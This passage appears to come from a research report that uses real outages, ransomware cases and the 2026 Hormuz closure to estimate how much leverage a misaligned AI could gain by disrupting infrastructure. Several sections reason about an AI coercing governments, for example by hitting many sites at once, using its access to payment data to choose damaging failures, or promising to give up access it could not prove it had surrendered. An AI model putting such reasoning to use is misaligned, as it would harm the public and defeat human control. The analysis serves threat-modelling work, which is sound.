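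Customers of Lloyds Bank and Halifax in Britain had trouble reaching their accounts, as did users of the American payment app Venmo. Delta and United reported only minor flight delays. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses between $38 million and $581 million. Some of Amazon's customers outside Virginia also had trouble, because a few of its worldwide functions depended on the computers there. A backup in another region helps only if it doesn't need the part that failed, as with the pairs of suppliers in the Ecuadorian model.

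Shorter outages are routine. Britain's nine largest banks had at least 158 IT failures between January 2023 and February 2025, totalling 803 hours, or about five hours per failure (Payment Expert, 2025). The public complained and parliament asked questions, but threatening to cause one more such outage would give an AI very little leverage.

### A crash that markets reversed

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Prices were already falling over worries about Greek debt when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell later at a price fixed now.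 These contracts tracked the main share index. The firm's program sold at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began trading the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they accounted for about half of all trading but added only about 200 contracts to their holdings. This raised trading volume even though few new buyers had arrived. The program set its selling rate by trading volume, so it sold faster. Other firms paused their systems or stopped offering to buy. Some shares then traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

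At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard called a circuit breaker stopped trading in the contract at the futures exchange for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and most prices were back near their earlier levels by 3:00. Such pauses give people time to check whether anything has changed outside the market, and give traders' programs time to find other buyers.

After the crash, regulators extended circuit breakers to individual shares and tightened the market-wide ones. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at 5,000 yesterday, a fall of 7% to 4,650 stops all trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% to 4,350 stops it again, and a fall of 20% to 4,000 ends trading for the day. The 15-minute pauses don't apply near the close.

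Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. Some people still lost a lot of money, since a sale at $17 stood even if the share had been worth $40 at 2:40. Exchanges could cancel these trades because, at the time, shares and money changed hands three days after a trade, and that hadn't happened yet. They could not have done this with money sent through a system like CHAPS, where payments are final at once.

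An AI that made prices fall without changing anything else would have a weak threat, since an exchange could halt trading and cancel the worst trades within hours. Cancelling a trade largely restores the earlier situation if the shares and the money are where they were before. Missed deliveries can't be reversed this way. If a dialysis clinic has no power on Monday, getting twice as much on Tuesday doesn't undo the delay in its patients' treatment.

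Pausing trading does not restore prices that fell for a good reason. In March 2020, market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on four days, but prices kept falling because the pandemic was going to hurt companies. If investors believed that an AI could keep shutting down ports, a pause would not persuade them to pay the old prices. The fall in prices would then result from the AI's leverage over ports and would be of little use as a threat by itself.

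### Japan after the 2011 earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami that hit Japan on 11 March 2011 tested supply chains more severely than any recent software fault. The four worst-affected prefectures produced less than 5% of the country's output, but many companies elsewhere bought from or sold to companies there. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei, Saito and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2021) traced the damage from company to company using a credit-reporting agency's records, in which companies name their main suppliers and customers. It compared firms outside the disaster area that had trading partners inside it with firms that had only distant connections to it, before and after the earthquake.

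Sales growth over the following year was 3.6 percentage points lower among firms with suppliers in the disaster area, and 2.9 points lower among firms with customers there. Losses therefore spread both up and down the supply chain, as Diem and colleagues assume in their Hungarian model. They also reached suppliers of suppliers and customers of customers. Carvalho and his co-authors used a model of the whole network to estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points the following year.

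That is a large loss, close to $30 billion at the time, and about what Japan would have lost if the four prefectures had produced a tenth less for a year and nobody else had been affected. It is still far smaller than the 23% of output that the Hungarian model attributes to the failure of one critical company, or the 94% for two companies in Ecuador. The Japanese data reflect how people adapted, which those models largely leave out.

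A yearly average also hides the worst months. Toyota's production in Japan was down 78% in April, partly because of damage to a Renesas factory north of Tokyo that made a large share of the world's control chips for cars. Renesas resumed production there in June, sooner than it had first expected, after carmakers and other companies sent people to help. At the peak, about 2,500 people a day worked on the repairs. An AI might have had considerable leverage over Japanese carmakers in April and very little by the autumn, which fits the invented timetable in which an economy suffers most in the first month.

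### Repair without an opponent

In all these accidents, people could concentrate on repair because nobody was working against them. France could send power to Spain without worrying that an attacker would bring the grid down again. CrowdStrike knew which update was at fault and told its customers how to remove it. The Renesas engineers could assume that nobody would sabotage the machines they had repaired. After a deliberate attack, engineers may have to search for hidden access and check backups before they reconnect anything, even if the attacker has left.

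The restoration times are therefore closer to lower limits than to forecasts of what a capable AI could achieve. We can't learn from accidents how much longer repairs would take if an AI were obstructing them. The physical evidence applies better to deliberate attacks. Batteries drain and food spoils at the same rate whatever caused the outage, and a shop with a generator can still serve customers. These facts can help estimate the daily loss, but the number of days remains uncertain.

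### Paying without a network

The simplest backup for electronic payments is cash, but people need to have it before the power fails. Fewer than 4% of Spanish cash machines had their own power source that lasted longer than the few minutes they need to shut down safely. *How do we pay when the power goes out?* (González Constán, 2026) reports that in the two days after the blackout, banks and security firms collected 15% more cash from the central bank to refill the machines than on the same days a year earlier. A European Central Bank article on the blackout and similar crises notes that authorities in several countries suggest keeping €70 to €100 in cash per household member, or enough for 72 hours of essentials. Keeping €70 to €100 for everyone in Spain would require €3.4 billion to €4.9 billion in cash.

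Cards can also work without a network. The terminal checks that the chip is genuine and the PIN is right, then approves the payment up to a limit the bank has stored on the chip. The shop sends the details later. Nobody checks the customer's balance in the meantime, so someone has to bear the loss if the account is empty. The risk is small over an afternoon but grows with each day offline.

Offline card payments are particularly important in Sweden because people there use little cash. The Swedish central bank, the Riksbank, agreed with banks, card companies and retailers to make them possible for food, medicine and fuel by 1 July 2026. In Spain such payments are still mostly limited to some large shops. Cremades and colleagues write that extending them would require shops, banks and regulators to agree on when offline mode should apply and who is liable. They mention Estonia as a country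 that has made progress. The digital euro, a planned electronic form of central bank money, would also have an offline version, but its adoption was still undecided in April 2026.

These methods would let people buy essentials for a few days, which is when an AI threatening card networks would otherwise affect the public most. They would not let shops restock or pay suppliers indefinitely.

### Forgotten procedures

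Manual fallback depends on staff knowing how to use it. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout in Spain*, collected accounts from ambulance services across the country and found that none had a plan for a blackout. Some had older radios that didn't depend on the mobile network, but staff seldom used them and often didn't know how. The researchers recommend paper procedures and regular drills. The failed black starts suggest a similar lack of practice. The expert panel called for realistic tests and joint training for grid operators at least every three years, according to Power Magazine.

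Old equipment is disappearing, along with the skills to use it. Copper telephone lines could carry power from the exchange to a simple handset, whereas a fibre connection needs electricity at both ends. *The Role of Legacy Mobile Networks in Infrastructure Resilience* (2025) reports that in the 2024 floods in southern Brazil, one operator's 2G base stations, its oldest, had the lowest failure rate of any generation, at 22%. However, only about 5% of the operator's stations still used 2G, and their lower failure rate may have been due to their location rather than their technology.

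This evidence is suggestive but thin. The ambulance crews' accounts come from a single day, and nobody had tested the same crews ten years earlier, so the accounts are better evidence that the crews lacked the skill than that they had lost it. The hospitals and surgeries that went back to paper in July 2024 show that many people can still manage for a day. But they only had to manage until technicians restarted the computers, and most of them had used the normal system the day before. Staff who had left a task to an AI for several years would have less to fall back on, unless their employer had kept them in practice.

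## Cyberattacks on firms and infrastructure

After a cyberattack, the attacker either doesn't want the service restored or wants to be paid first. Cyberattacks have disrupted shipping, electricity, fuel, payments and car manufacturing over the past decade. These cases give some evidence of how well people can repair systems while an opponent tries to stop them, and of what victims will concede to get their systems back.

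### Attacks that no payment could end

On 27 June 2017, malicious software known as NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies in dozens of countries. It made their computers unusable and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but the attackers had no working way to restore the data. Paying therefore did not make harm any less likely, so under the simple rule for when a target gives in, no payment was worth making. Victims sent about $10,000 in total. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at $10 billion, about a million times what victims paid.

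The Danish company Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade, lost most of its office computers. Its ships could still sail, but staff at many of its terminals couldn't tell which container was which, and lorries queued outside. Staff took bookings by WhatsApp and private email and tracked cargo on paper. Jim Hagemann Snabe, then the chairman, said that Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and handled only 20% less cargo than usual in the meantime. The company put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. It was lucky that a power cut had taken its office in Ghana offline before the attack, because that office held the only surviving copy of the records its network used to recognise users.

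In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distributors in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within six hours. The attackers had also damaged control equipment, so the distributors had to run parts of the grid manually for months. A year later, an attack on one substation near Kyiv cut about a fifth of the city's supply for just over an hour, and engineers again restored it by hand. Ukraine's older grid still had manual switches and staff who were used to working them. The attackers had also left the heavy equipment intact, unlike the missiles and drones that Russia has used against the same grid since 2022.

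On 29 December 2025, during snow and severe cold, attackers damaged control and communications equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They also tried to wipe computers at a manufacturing company and at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), published by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cyber response teams, compares the attacks to arson. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating. Security software blocked the attack on the heating plant, and no heat was lost. CERT Polska found that the national grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped. Intruders had been inside the heating plant's network as early as March, although investigators couldn't confirm that they were the same people.

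A smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, came closer to an outage. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) describes how a steam turbine and a water treatment system there shut down at about 7 a.m. The staff assumed that a contractor working on the site had made a mistake, and at about 7:30 they began resetting the controllers and reloading backups. The attackers remained in the network until about 10:10, but the shutdown was short and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The reset also erased evidence, and investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

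This is a small example of a repair succeeding while the attackers were still present, but they left the same morning. A persistent AI might have shut the turbine down again. It would also have had to convince the staff that it was responsible, since they already had a more ordinary explanation.

### Attacks for money

On 7 May 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline because it feared the attack would spread to the controls. It paid a $4.4 million ransom within a day, but the unlocking software it received was so slow that it relied largely on its own backups. Before the pipeline restarted on 12 May, drivers rushed to fill their tanks, which caused a shortage when the supply might have lasted several more days. More than 10,000 filling stations ran out of fuel.

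The gang never asked the government for anything. It said it wanted money, not trouble for society, and within about a week it said it was closing down. Causing a national emergency had brought the criminals much more attention from the authorities but no larger ransom. The concession was also partly reversible, since the FBI later recovered most of the bitcoin.

A cyberattack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 left many American clinics able to treat patients but unable to get paid. The company, part of the insurer UnitedHealth, passed claims from doctors, hospitals and pharmacies to insurers and helped route the money back. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% said the attack affected patient care. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion without interest, and the public insurer Medicare advanced more than $3 billion.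 This gave clinics emergency cash, as a central bank can for banks. Electronic payments resumed after about three weeks, but Change's claims service did not fully recover until November.

UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, and a second group then claimed to have the stolen data and demanded more. The attack cost the company about $3.1 billion that year. The payment was worth making if it had a good chance of saving even 1% of that, however little UnitedHealth trusted the criminals. Ransoms are usually small relative to what the victim stands to lose, and the victim gives up only money, so ransom payments are weak evidence that a government would surrender control over an AI to end an outage.

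Jaguar Land Rover stopped making cars for about five weeks from 1 September 2025 after a cyberattack. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The carmaker bore over half of the loss. Suppliers bore much of the rest, as they could not easily sell a seat or a dashboard made for a Range Rover to anyone else. Some cut hours or jobs, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep money flowing to them. The centre published its estimate in October, when production was just starting to recover, so the figure depends on assumptions about how quickly the factories would catch up.

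The loss from the Jaguar Land Rover attack was small relative to national output, about a quarter of what Britain produces in a day. British car production fell by more than a quarter in September, which took less than 0.2 percentage points off the month's GDP. Car buyers could wait or choose another make, while patients and drivers with empty tanks had less choice. Jaguar Land Rover did not report paying a ransom.

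### Banks cut off from their supplier

Most attacks on financial companies end within hours, which makes it hard to measure how the damage spreads. In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2023) used confidential Federal Reserve records to study one that lasted several days. The attack hit a company that more than 50 banks and credit unions used to send payments to Fedwire, the American counterpart to CHAPS. The company took its servers offline to limit the damage, and its customers lost their usual connection. Kotidis and Schreft withhold the company's name, the date and the exact length of the attack to protect those involved, so outsiders cannot check the analysis.

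The study compared each bank's payments with those on the same weekday a week earlier. It then compared the change at banks that used the supplier with the change at other banks, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as an interest rate change. On the first day, the supplier's customers sent 33% fewer payments than they otherwise would have, and the value of their payments was 46% lower.

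These banks could still enter payments by hand on a website or phone them in, usually no more than three per call. Staff needed prior authorisation and had to prove who they were, and many banks started late. On the first day, only 74% of these banks sent any payments, compared with the usual 93%. They sent larger payments than usual in the afternoon and evening, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open late. Without the evening payments, the value of their payments would have fallen by 51% instead of 46%.

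The supplier's customers normally sent 0.7% of the money that passed through Fedwire. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that the attack disrupted 46% of this, or 0.32% of the total, so fallback saved just over half of the money. But the customers together sent 72% less than on the same day a week earlier, a drop of about 0.5% of the total. On that measure, fallback saved little more than a quarter. The two figures can differ because the 46% is an average over pairs of banks, in which a pair that exchanges little counts as much as one that exchanges a lot.

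Over the middle days of the attack, the fall in the value banks sent narrowed to 20%, although the supplier had reconnected hardly anyone. Practice with the manual methods evidently helped. Yet on the last day, banks that were still cut off sent 46% less, the same drop as on the first day. These banks may have coped worst throughout. Kotidis and Schreft conclude in the version published in 2025 that large banks performed better, whereas in their earlier draft they had found that size made almost no difference.

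The shortage also reached banks that did not use the supplier. The exposed banks received an average of 15% of their incoming payments from the supplier's customers, and a bank with that share lost roughly a tenth of its incoming money on the first day. The very largest banks covered the gap from their reserves. Some other large banks borrowed from other lenders, and small banks with few reserves were more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve. The exposed banks also sent payments in the evening, and so avoided passing the shortage on to others. Outside banking, credit also reduced the damage from NotPetya, according to research by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva on bank credit lines and trade credit, which Kotidis and Schreft cite.

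The study is good evidence that reserves, loans and longer hours can contain a shortage that begins with less than 1% of payments. It is weaker evidence about an attack on the ten banks that send 60% of payments, because most of the biggest banks connect to Fedwire directly and did not use this supplier. The pre-mortem described earlier suggests that losing even one of the five most active banks would do far more harm.

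### Why fewer victims pay

In a typical ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment for the key. Many now steal data as well, or instead, and threaten to publish it. Coveware, a company that handles such cases for victims, has the best-known figures on the share of victims who pay. That share was around 85% in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*, which quotes a post about Coveware's figures. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports 28% in the first quarter of 2024, 36% in the second, and a record low of 19% in the second quarter of 2026.

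Chainalysis and the security company Sophos publish comparable figures. Chainalysis tracks ransoms paid in cryptocurrency, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports its estimates. Sophos commissions an annual survey, and *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers 2,158 organisations that criminals had attacked in the previous year. The table shows both series next to yearly averages of Coveware's quarterly rates.

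| Year | Coveware clients who paid | Chainalysis estimate of victims who paid | Sophos survey: paid after encryption | Sophos survey: used backups after encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | 26% | 56% |
| 2021 | – | – | 32% | 57% |
| 2022 | – | 78.9% | 46% | 73% |
| 2023 | – | 72.2% | 46% | 70% |
| 2024 | 30% | 63.8% | 56% | 68% |
| 2025 | 24% | 28.8% | 49% | 54% |
| 2026 | 21% (first half) | – | 48% | 66% |

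All three companies have something to sell; Coveware, for example, belongs to Veeam, which makes backup software. Coveware acknowledges that its cases are not a representative sample, and it generally advises against paying, so part of the fall may reflect clients taking its advice. The Chainalysis rate fell by more than half in a single year, while the number of attacks claimed by criminals rose by 50%. If the rate counts those claims as attacks, exaggerated claims would make it understate how often victims pay.

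The survey does not support the obvious explanation for the decline, which is that companies with better backups can restore their own data without buying a key. Between 2020 and 2026, the share of victims who restored encrypted data from backups rose from 56% to 66%, but the share who paid also rose, from 26% to 48%. In 2025, backup use fell sharply and payments fell too. At least 14% of victims in 2026 must have both used backups and paid, because the two shares add up to 114%. They may have had incomplete backups, or paid to keep stolen data private.

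The share of attacked organisations that paid a ransom fell mainly because victims, or their security software, stopped a larger share of attacks before criminals could encrypt data. In the 2023 survey, criminals encrypted data in 76% of attacks, and 46% of those victims paid, which comes to 35% of all the organisations attacked. In 2026 the figures were 56% and 48%, or 27% of all organisations attacked. Victims with encrypted data had become slightly more likely to pay, so neither backups nor resolve explains the drop.

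Only 15% of Coveware's clients pay when criminals have stolen data without encrypting it. Backups can't explain this either, since restoring a file doesn't stop someone else from publishing it. The more likely reason is that victims can tell whether a decryption key works, but nobody can prove that a criminal has deleted every copy of stolen data. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that when police took over the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026, after someone reportedly paid a ransom for data stolen from the software company Klue, another gang turned out to have samples of it. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* reports that Coveware also credits police, lawyers and security staff for the trend.

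An AI offering to end a blackout would be promising both to restore power and to give up its access to the grid. Officials could see power return, as a company can see that its files open again. But they could not verify that the AI had given up its access, so they would have the same reason for doubt as a company that is told its stolen data has been deleted.

The rule that leverage shrinks as restoration gets faster fits the data better than the backup theory does. Victims' average recovery time fell from five weeks in the 2024 survey to three weeks in 2026. Over the same period, the share of victims who paid after encryption fell from 56% to 48%, and the median payment fell by 62%. Under the rule, the largest ransom worth paying would fall by about 40% if the daily loss stayed the same. However, the data cover only two years and a changing group of victims, and falling demands could account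 for the smaller payments. A better test would compare how long each company expected to be down with what it agreed to pay.

Some victims are also under more pressure than others to restore services quickly. In the 2026 survey, 72% of local and state governments with encrypted data paid a ransom, compared with 32% of retailers. Sophos suggests that public bodies often have to restore services to citizens quickly, while shops may be able to wait. An AI might therefore find a city council easier to coerce than a national government, although a council could offer it much less.

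### Many targets at once

The victims in these cases had little competition for the people and equipment they needed to recover. In 2015, for example, Ukrainian crews had about 30 substations to restore. An AI that could run many attacks in parallel might make hundreds of victims compete for the same crews, spare parts and specialists, so each would wait longer even if no single repair was harder.

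Suppose a country has ten repair crews, and each takes two days to restore a substation. If ten substations fail, all are working again after two days. If 100 fail, the crews restore ten every two days, so the last comes back on day 20 and the average outage lasts 11 days. An attack ten times as large therefore causes 55 times as many days of lost service (1,100 instead of 20). Under the compliance rule, an owner who expects to wait 11 days instead of two would pay up to 5.5 times as much to end the outage, if the daily loss and the chances of harm are the same.

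Officials can reduce the total loss by choosing what to repair first. If ten of the 100 substations cause half the daily loss, repairing those first cuts the total by more than a third. Officials can also train extra staff, borrow crews from abroad and keep spares. Physical destruction would be harder to deal with, because manufacturers can take two years or more to deliver a large power transformer, and a country that needed dozens at once would have to queue with other buyers. No publicly known cyberattack on a grid has caused damage on that scale.

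NotPetya is the closest real precedent for an attack on many organisations at once, and most of its victims could make repairs in parallel because they had their own technical staff. Ordinary computers are also easier to fix when the fault is the same everywhere, since the same instructions work for everyone. An AI could avoid this by causing a different fault at each site, but it would then have to prepare each attack separately and keep them all hidden until it launched them. Even an AI that did very well in cyber tests might struggle with the variety of real equipment. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers studied the network for a week and still failed to connect to some of its machines.

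## Economic disruption used by states to force concessions

Governments use economic pressure to demand policy changes, which are closer to what a misaligned AI might want than the money that criminals mostly seek. In the largest recent case, which is still unresolved, Iran has obstructed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz since 28 February 2026. The strait lies between Iran and Oman and is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest. About 20 million barrels of crude oil and petroleum products passed through it each day in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in UA.News' *Brent oil rises nearly 5% after Iran's statements on mines near Hormuz*. So did about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas.

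### How Iran closed the strait

On 28 February the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran and killed its supreme leader. America's top generals had warned President Trump that Iran might respond by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Trump expected Iran to give in first, and thought the navy could reopen the strait if Iran didn't. Iran's threat to shipping therefore failed to deter the attack, and Iran turned to using it to force concessions.

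Iran didn't need to attack many ships to disrupt shipping. Tanker traffic fell almost to zero within days because shipowners kept their vessels away. By late April, Iran had attacked about 30 merchant vessels and laid some mines, and around 2,000 ships and 20,000 sailors were stuck in the Gulf.

Higher insurance costs alone can't explain why the ships stopped. Just before the war, cover for one passage cost between 0.2% and 0.4% of a ship's value, and by 9 March rates had risen four- to sixfold in a week. For a tanker worth $100 million, that is very roughly $1 million to $2 million a trip. The largest tankers carry about two million barrels, so the premium came to around a dollar a barrel or less, when oil cost about $100 a barrel. Owners could have paid that if they had been confident the ship and its crew would get through. As when Colonial Pipeline shut down its own pipeline in 2021,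 the victims' caution caused much of the damage.

### Who paid for it

By 12 March, Kuwait, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had together cut oil production by at least 10 million barrels a day. Russell Hardy, head of the oil trader Vitol, said on 21 April that the world had already lost 600 to 700 million barrels. That is about 12 or 13 million a day, more than a tenth of what the world uses. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from a little over $70 a barrel to a peak of $126.

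Governments drew on their oil reserves. By early December the American reserve was at its lowest since records began in 1982, partly because of the war in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes*. China, which had about a billion barrels in storage, cut its imports and refined less.

The world economy kept growing. In July the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3% for 2026 and said that demand driven by AI was offsetting much of the harm from the oil shortage. This is only a forecast, and nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without the war. But it is consistent with Baqaee and Farhi's estimate that the oil shortages of the 1970s, which were similar in size and lasted longer, reduced world output by well under 1%.

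The losses were very uneven. The UN Development Programme estimated in March that the war could cost Arab economies between $120 billion and $194 billion, or roughly 4% to 6% of their output. Gulf states import most of their food through the strait. Asia was also exposed, because it bought 84% of the crude shipped through the strait in 2024. The United States produces a lot of oil, but its drivers still pay the world price. Researchers at Brown University estimated in May that higher fuel prices had cost American consumers more than $40 billion, or over $300 per household. That is around half a billion dollars a day, or about 0.6% of the country's output.

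Most of the harm fell on people who couldn't grant what Iran wanted, such as Kuwaitis and Indians, who could not lift American sanctions or stop American bombing. A cost of half a billion dollars a day is small for a government at war, but it may have mattered more than its size suggests, because petrol prices are displayed on every main road and an election was due in November.

### What the June memorandum gave Iran

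In March Iran demanded an end to the attacks on itself and its allies, guarantees against new ones, war reparations and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait. In April it added the end of all sanctions and the release of its frozen assets. The two sides agreed a truce on 8 April, hours after Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight". The timing makes it hard to tell whether Iran's leverage, America's threat or both sides' losses in the war produced the truce.

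Ships still could not pass freely. By one account, Iran had lost track of some of its own mines and could not have fully reopened the strait even if it had wanted to. Talks in Islamabad failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports.

The two presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June, 109 days after the closure began. Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) has the full text. The table compares the memorandum's 14 points with what Iran wanted and what followed.

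| What Iran wanted | What the memorandum provided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An end to the attacks | A permanent end to military operations, including in Lebanon | The United States and Iran were fighting again in three weeks |
| An end to the blockade | The US Navy to withdraw it within 30 days | Lifted on 18 June, restored on 14 July |
| Freedom to sell oil | American waivers until sanctions ended | A waiver from 21 June, revoked on 7 July |
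| Its frozen assets | Full access, by procedures still to be agreed | Iran was still asking for them in late November |
| Reparations | A plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction, to be settled within 60 days | No final deal |
| An end to sanctions | A timetable in the final deal | No final deal |
| Sovereignty over the strait | Talks with Oman about running it, in line with international law | Still in dispute |

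In return, Iran promised to use its "best efforts" to give merchant ships safe passage, without charge "for 60 days only", and to clear the mines within 30 days. It repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed in principle to dilute its enriched uranium under international supervision.

The closure had evidently won Iran some concessions. The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026) quotes an American official describing the deal as "fundamentally an agreement that allows us to open the Strait of Hormuz immediately". The oil waiver gave Iran more than it had before the war, when American sanctions covered its exports. Some shipowners had also reportedly paid tolls of up to $2 million per passage. But the memorandum postponed Iran's largest demands, and the parts that took effect immediately were easy to reverse.

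### Why it lasted three weeks

The first dispute was over who controlled the route. On 27 June a maritime centre under the US Navy announced a wider shipping lane near the coast of Oman. DNA India's *Iran condemns US oil sanctions move as 'breach' of MoU* reported that Iran's military insisted the only safe route was the one Iran had designated. Iran also planned to charge fees once the 60 days ended, which the US secretary of state had said would make a deal "unfeasible". It regarded Israel's continued strikes in Lebanon as a breach.

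A separate one-week truce on attacks against ships then expired without a replacement, according to Kurdistan 24's *US Treasury Revokes License Allowing Iranian Oil Sales* (2026). Iran fired on merchant ships on 6 July. The next day, the United States revoked the oil waiver, 16 days after issuing it, and resumed its air strikes. Singh's *US revokes Iran oil sanctions waiver* quotes an American official who called the memorandum "entirely performance-based" and reports that Iran's foreign ministry called the revocation a gross violation of the memorandum's tenth article. Days later, the United States wanted Iran to pledge publicly not to attack ships or charge tolls, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026).

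This is the commitment problem from bargaining theory. Iran kept the means to attack ships, and the US Treasury could cancel a waiver in an afternoon. The memorandum called for a body to monitor compliance, but the two governments had not yet set it up. Each government therefore judged the other's compliance for itself, and each concluded that the other had broken the deal.

### More attacks and more oil

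Kpler, a company that tracks shipping, counted only six vessels crossing the strait on one Monday in early August, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Shipping traffic at key Gulf waterways little changed on uncertain US-Iran talks*. That was probably an undercount, since many ships cross with their trackers off. Kpler estimated that Middle Eastern oil exports by all routes averaged more than 24 million barrels a day in the week to 18 October, slightly above the pre-war level.

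October was also the worst month of the war for attacks on ships. Lloyd's List Intelligence confirmed 37, according to AP's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast*. In March, fewer than 30 attacks had been enough to close the strait.

By October, the US Navy was protecting the lane near Oman and had cleared the mines from the main channel. Tankers crossed at night with their phones and tracking systems switched off, then transferred their cargo to other tankers waiting at a safe distance outside the strait. About a third of the region's crude was bypassing the strait through pipelines to the ports of Yanbu and Fujairah. Owners were also earning far more for the risk. AP reports that hiring a tanker now costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, up from $30,000 to $50,000, and that freight to Asia has reached $37 a barrel. Sailors have borne much of that risk, and 26 had died by early December.

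The fear that had closed the strait wore off, or at least people put a price on the risk. That took the world's strongest navy and more than seven months, much longer than the outages that software faults and cyberattacks have caused. An AI that could sustain a disruption for that long would have far more leverage than any hacker has had.

### What Iran's leverage is worth now

The US blockade has hurt Iran badly. The Pentagon estimated that Iran had lost $4.8 billion in oil revenue by 1 May, or about $270 million a day, while Trump put the loss at $500 million a day. Both figures come from the side that wanted the blockade to look effective, but shipping data also indicates serious harm. Iran kept selling to China from 136 million barrels it had stored outside the region, mostly on tankers off Malaysia and Singapore, but that stock is now gone. AP expects Iran's oil revenue to reach zero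 as soon as mid-December, once Chinese buyers have made their delayed payments.

Iran's terms for reopening the strait have become more modest. In late November its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran would open it within two days if the United States lifted the blockade, exempted Iranian oil from sanctions and released the frozen funds. Iran had already had the first two in June. The Americans would act on the first day and Iran on the second, and Araghchi has offered to shorten this to one day or even two hours, according to El Balad's *عراقجي*. That would give Iran less time to cheat, but the Americans still would not know what Iran would do in the following month. Prothom Alo's *Tankers struck in Hormuz, as Iran says held talks with mediator Qatar* reports that Iran's wider conditions for peace still include an end to the war on all fronts.

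By early December the United States seemed in no hurry to reach an agreement. Trump said on 1 December that it no longer needed one, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026). Oil cost about $95 a barrel, roughly 30% more than before the war, and Gulf crude exports had slipped back in November to about 80% of their earlier level. Hamidreza Azizi, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told AP that the continuing flow of oil had weakened Iran's leverage, and that Iran might rather risk escalation now than wait until it was weaker still. A declining power in Fearon's model fights early for the same reason. Fighting around the strait has now become more intense than at any time since the summer, and Iran has threatened oil terminals across the region if anyone attacks its own energy sites, according to Khaleej Times' *Oil extends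 rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026).

A second closure of the Strait of Hormuz would probably give less leverage than the first. Gulf states plan to spend $20 billion to $30 billion on bypass pipelines over the next four or five years. Their national oil companies will probably also store more oil near their customers, according to an analyst in Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026).

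The blockade is also a test of economic coercion, this time by the stronger side. After about 200 days under blockade, in two stretches, Iran had lost most of its export income and softened its terms, but it still refused to let its enriched uranium leave the country.

### Whoever controls the hub

Iran owes its position to geography, but *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes choke points that governments and companies have built themselves. In networks such as those for payments and data, newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. For example, after pressure from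 the United States, the EU required SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment instructions between banks, to disconnect many Iranian banks in 2012.

Authority is important to this argument. A company at a hub obeys because a government can fine it or jail its managers, so the pressure can last as long as the law does. An AI inside a payment company would have access but no authority, and could lose that access as soon as someone noticed. It might make better use of the panopticon effect. An AI that a bank employs to check payments sees who is paying whom in its normal work, so before disrupting anything it could learn a lot about which failures would hurt most.

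In 2025, China won concessions from the United States by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many other products. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. On 4 April, in response to steep new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Some carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for a week in May. That month the two countries cut their tariffs on each other, and in June the United States agreed to relax some of its own export restrictions, including those on chip-design software, in exchange for more licences.

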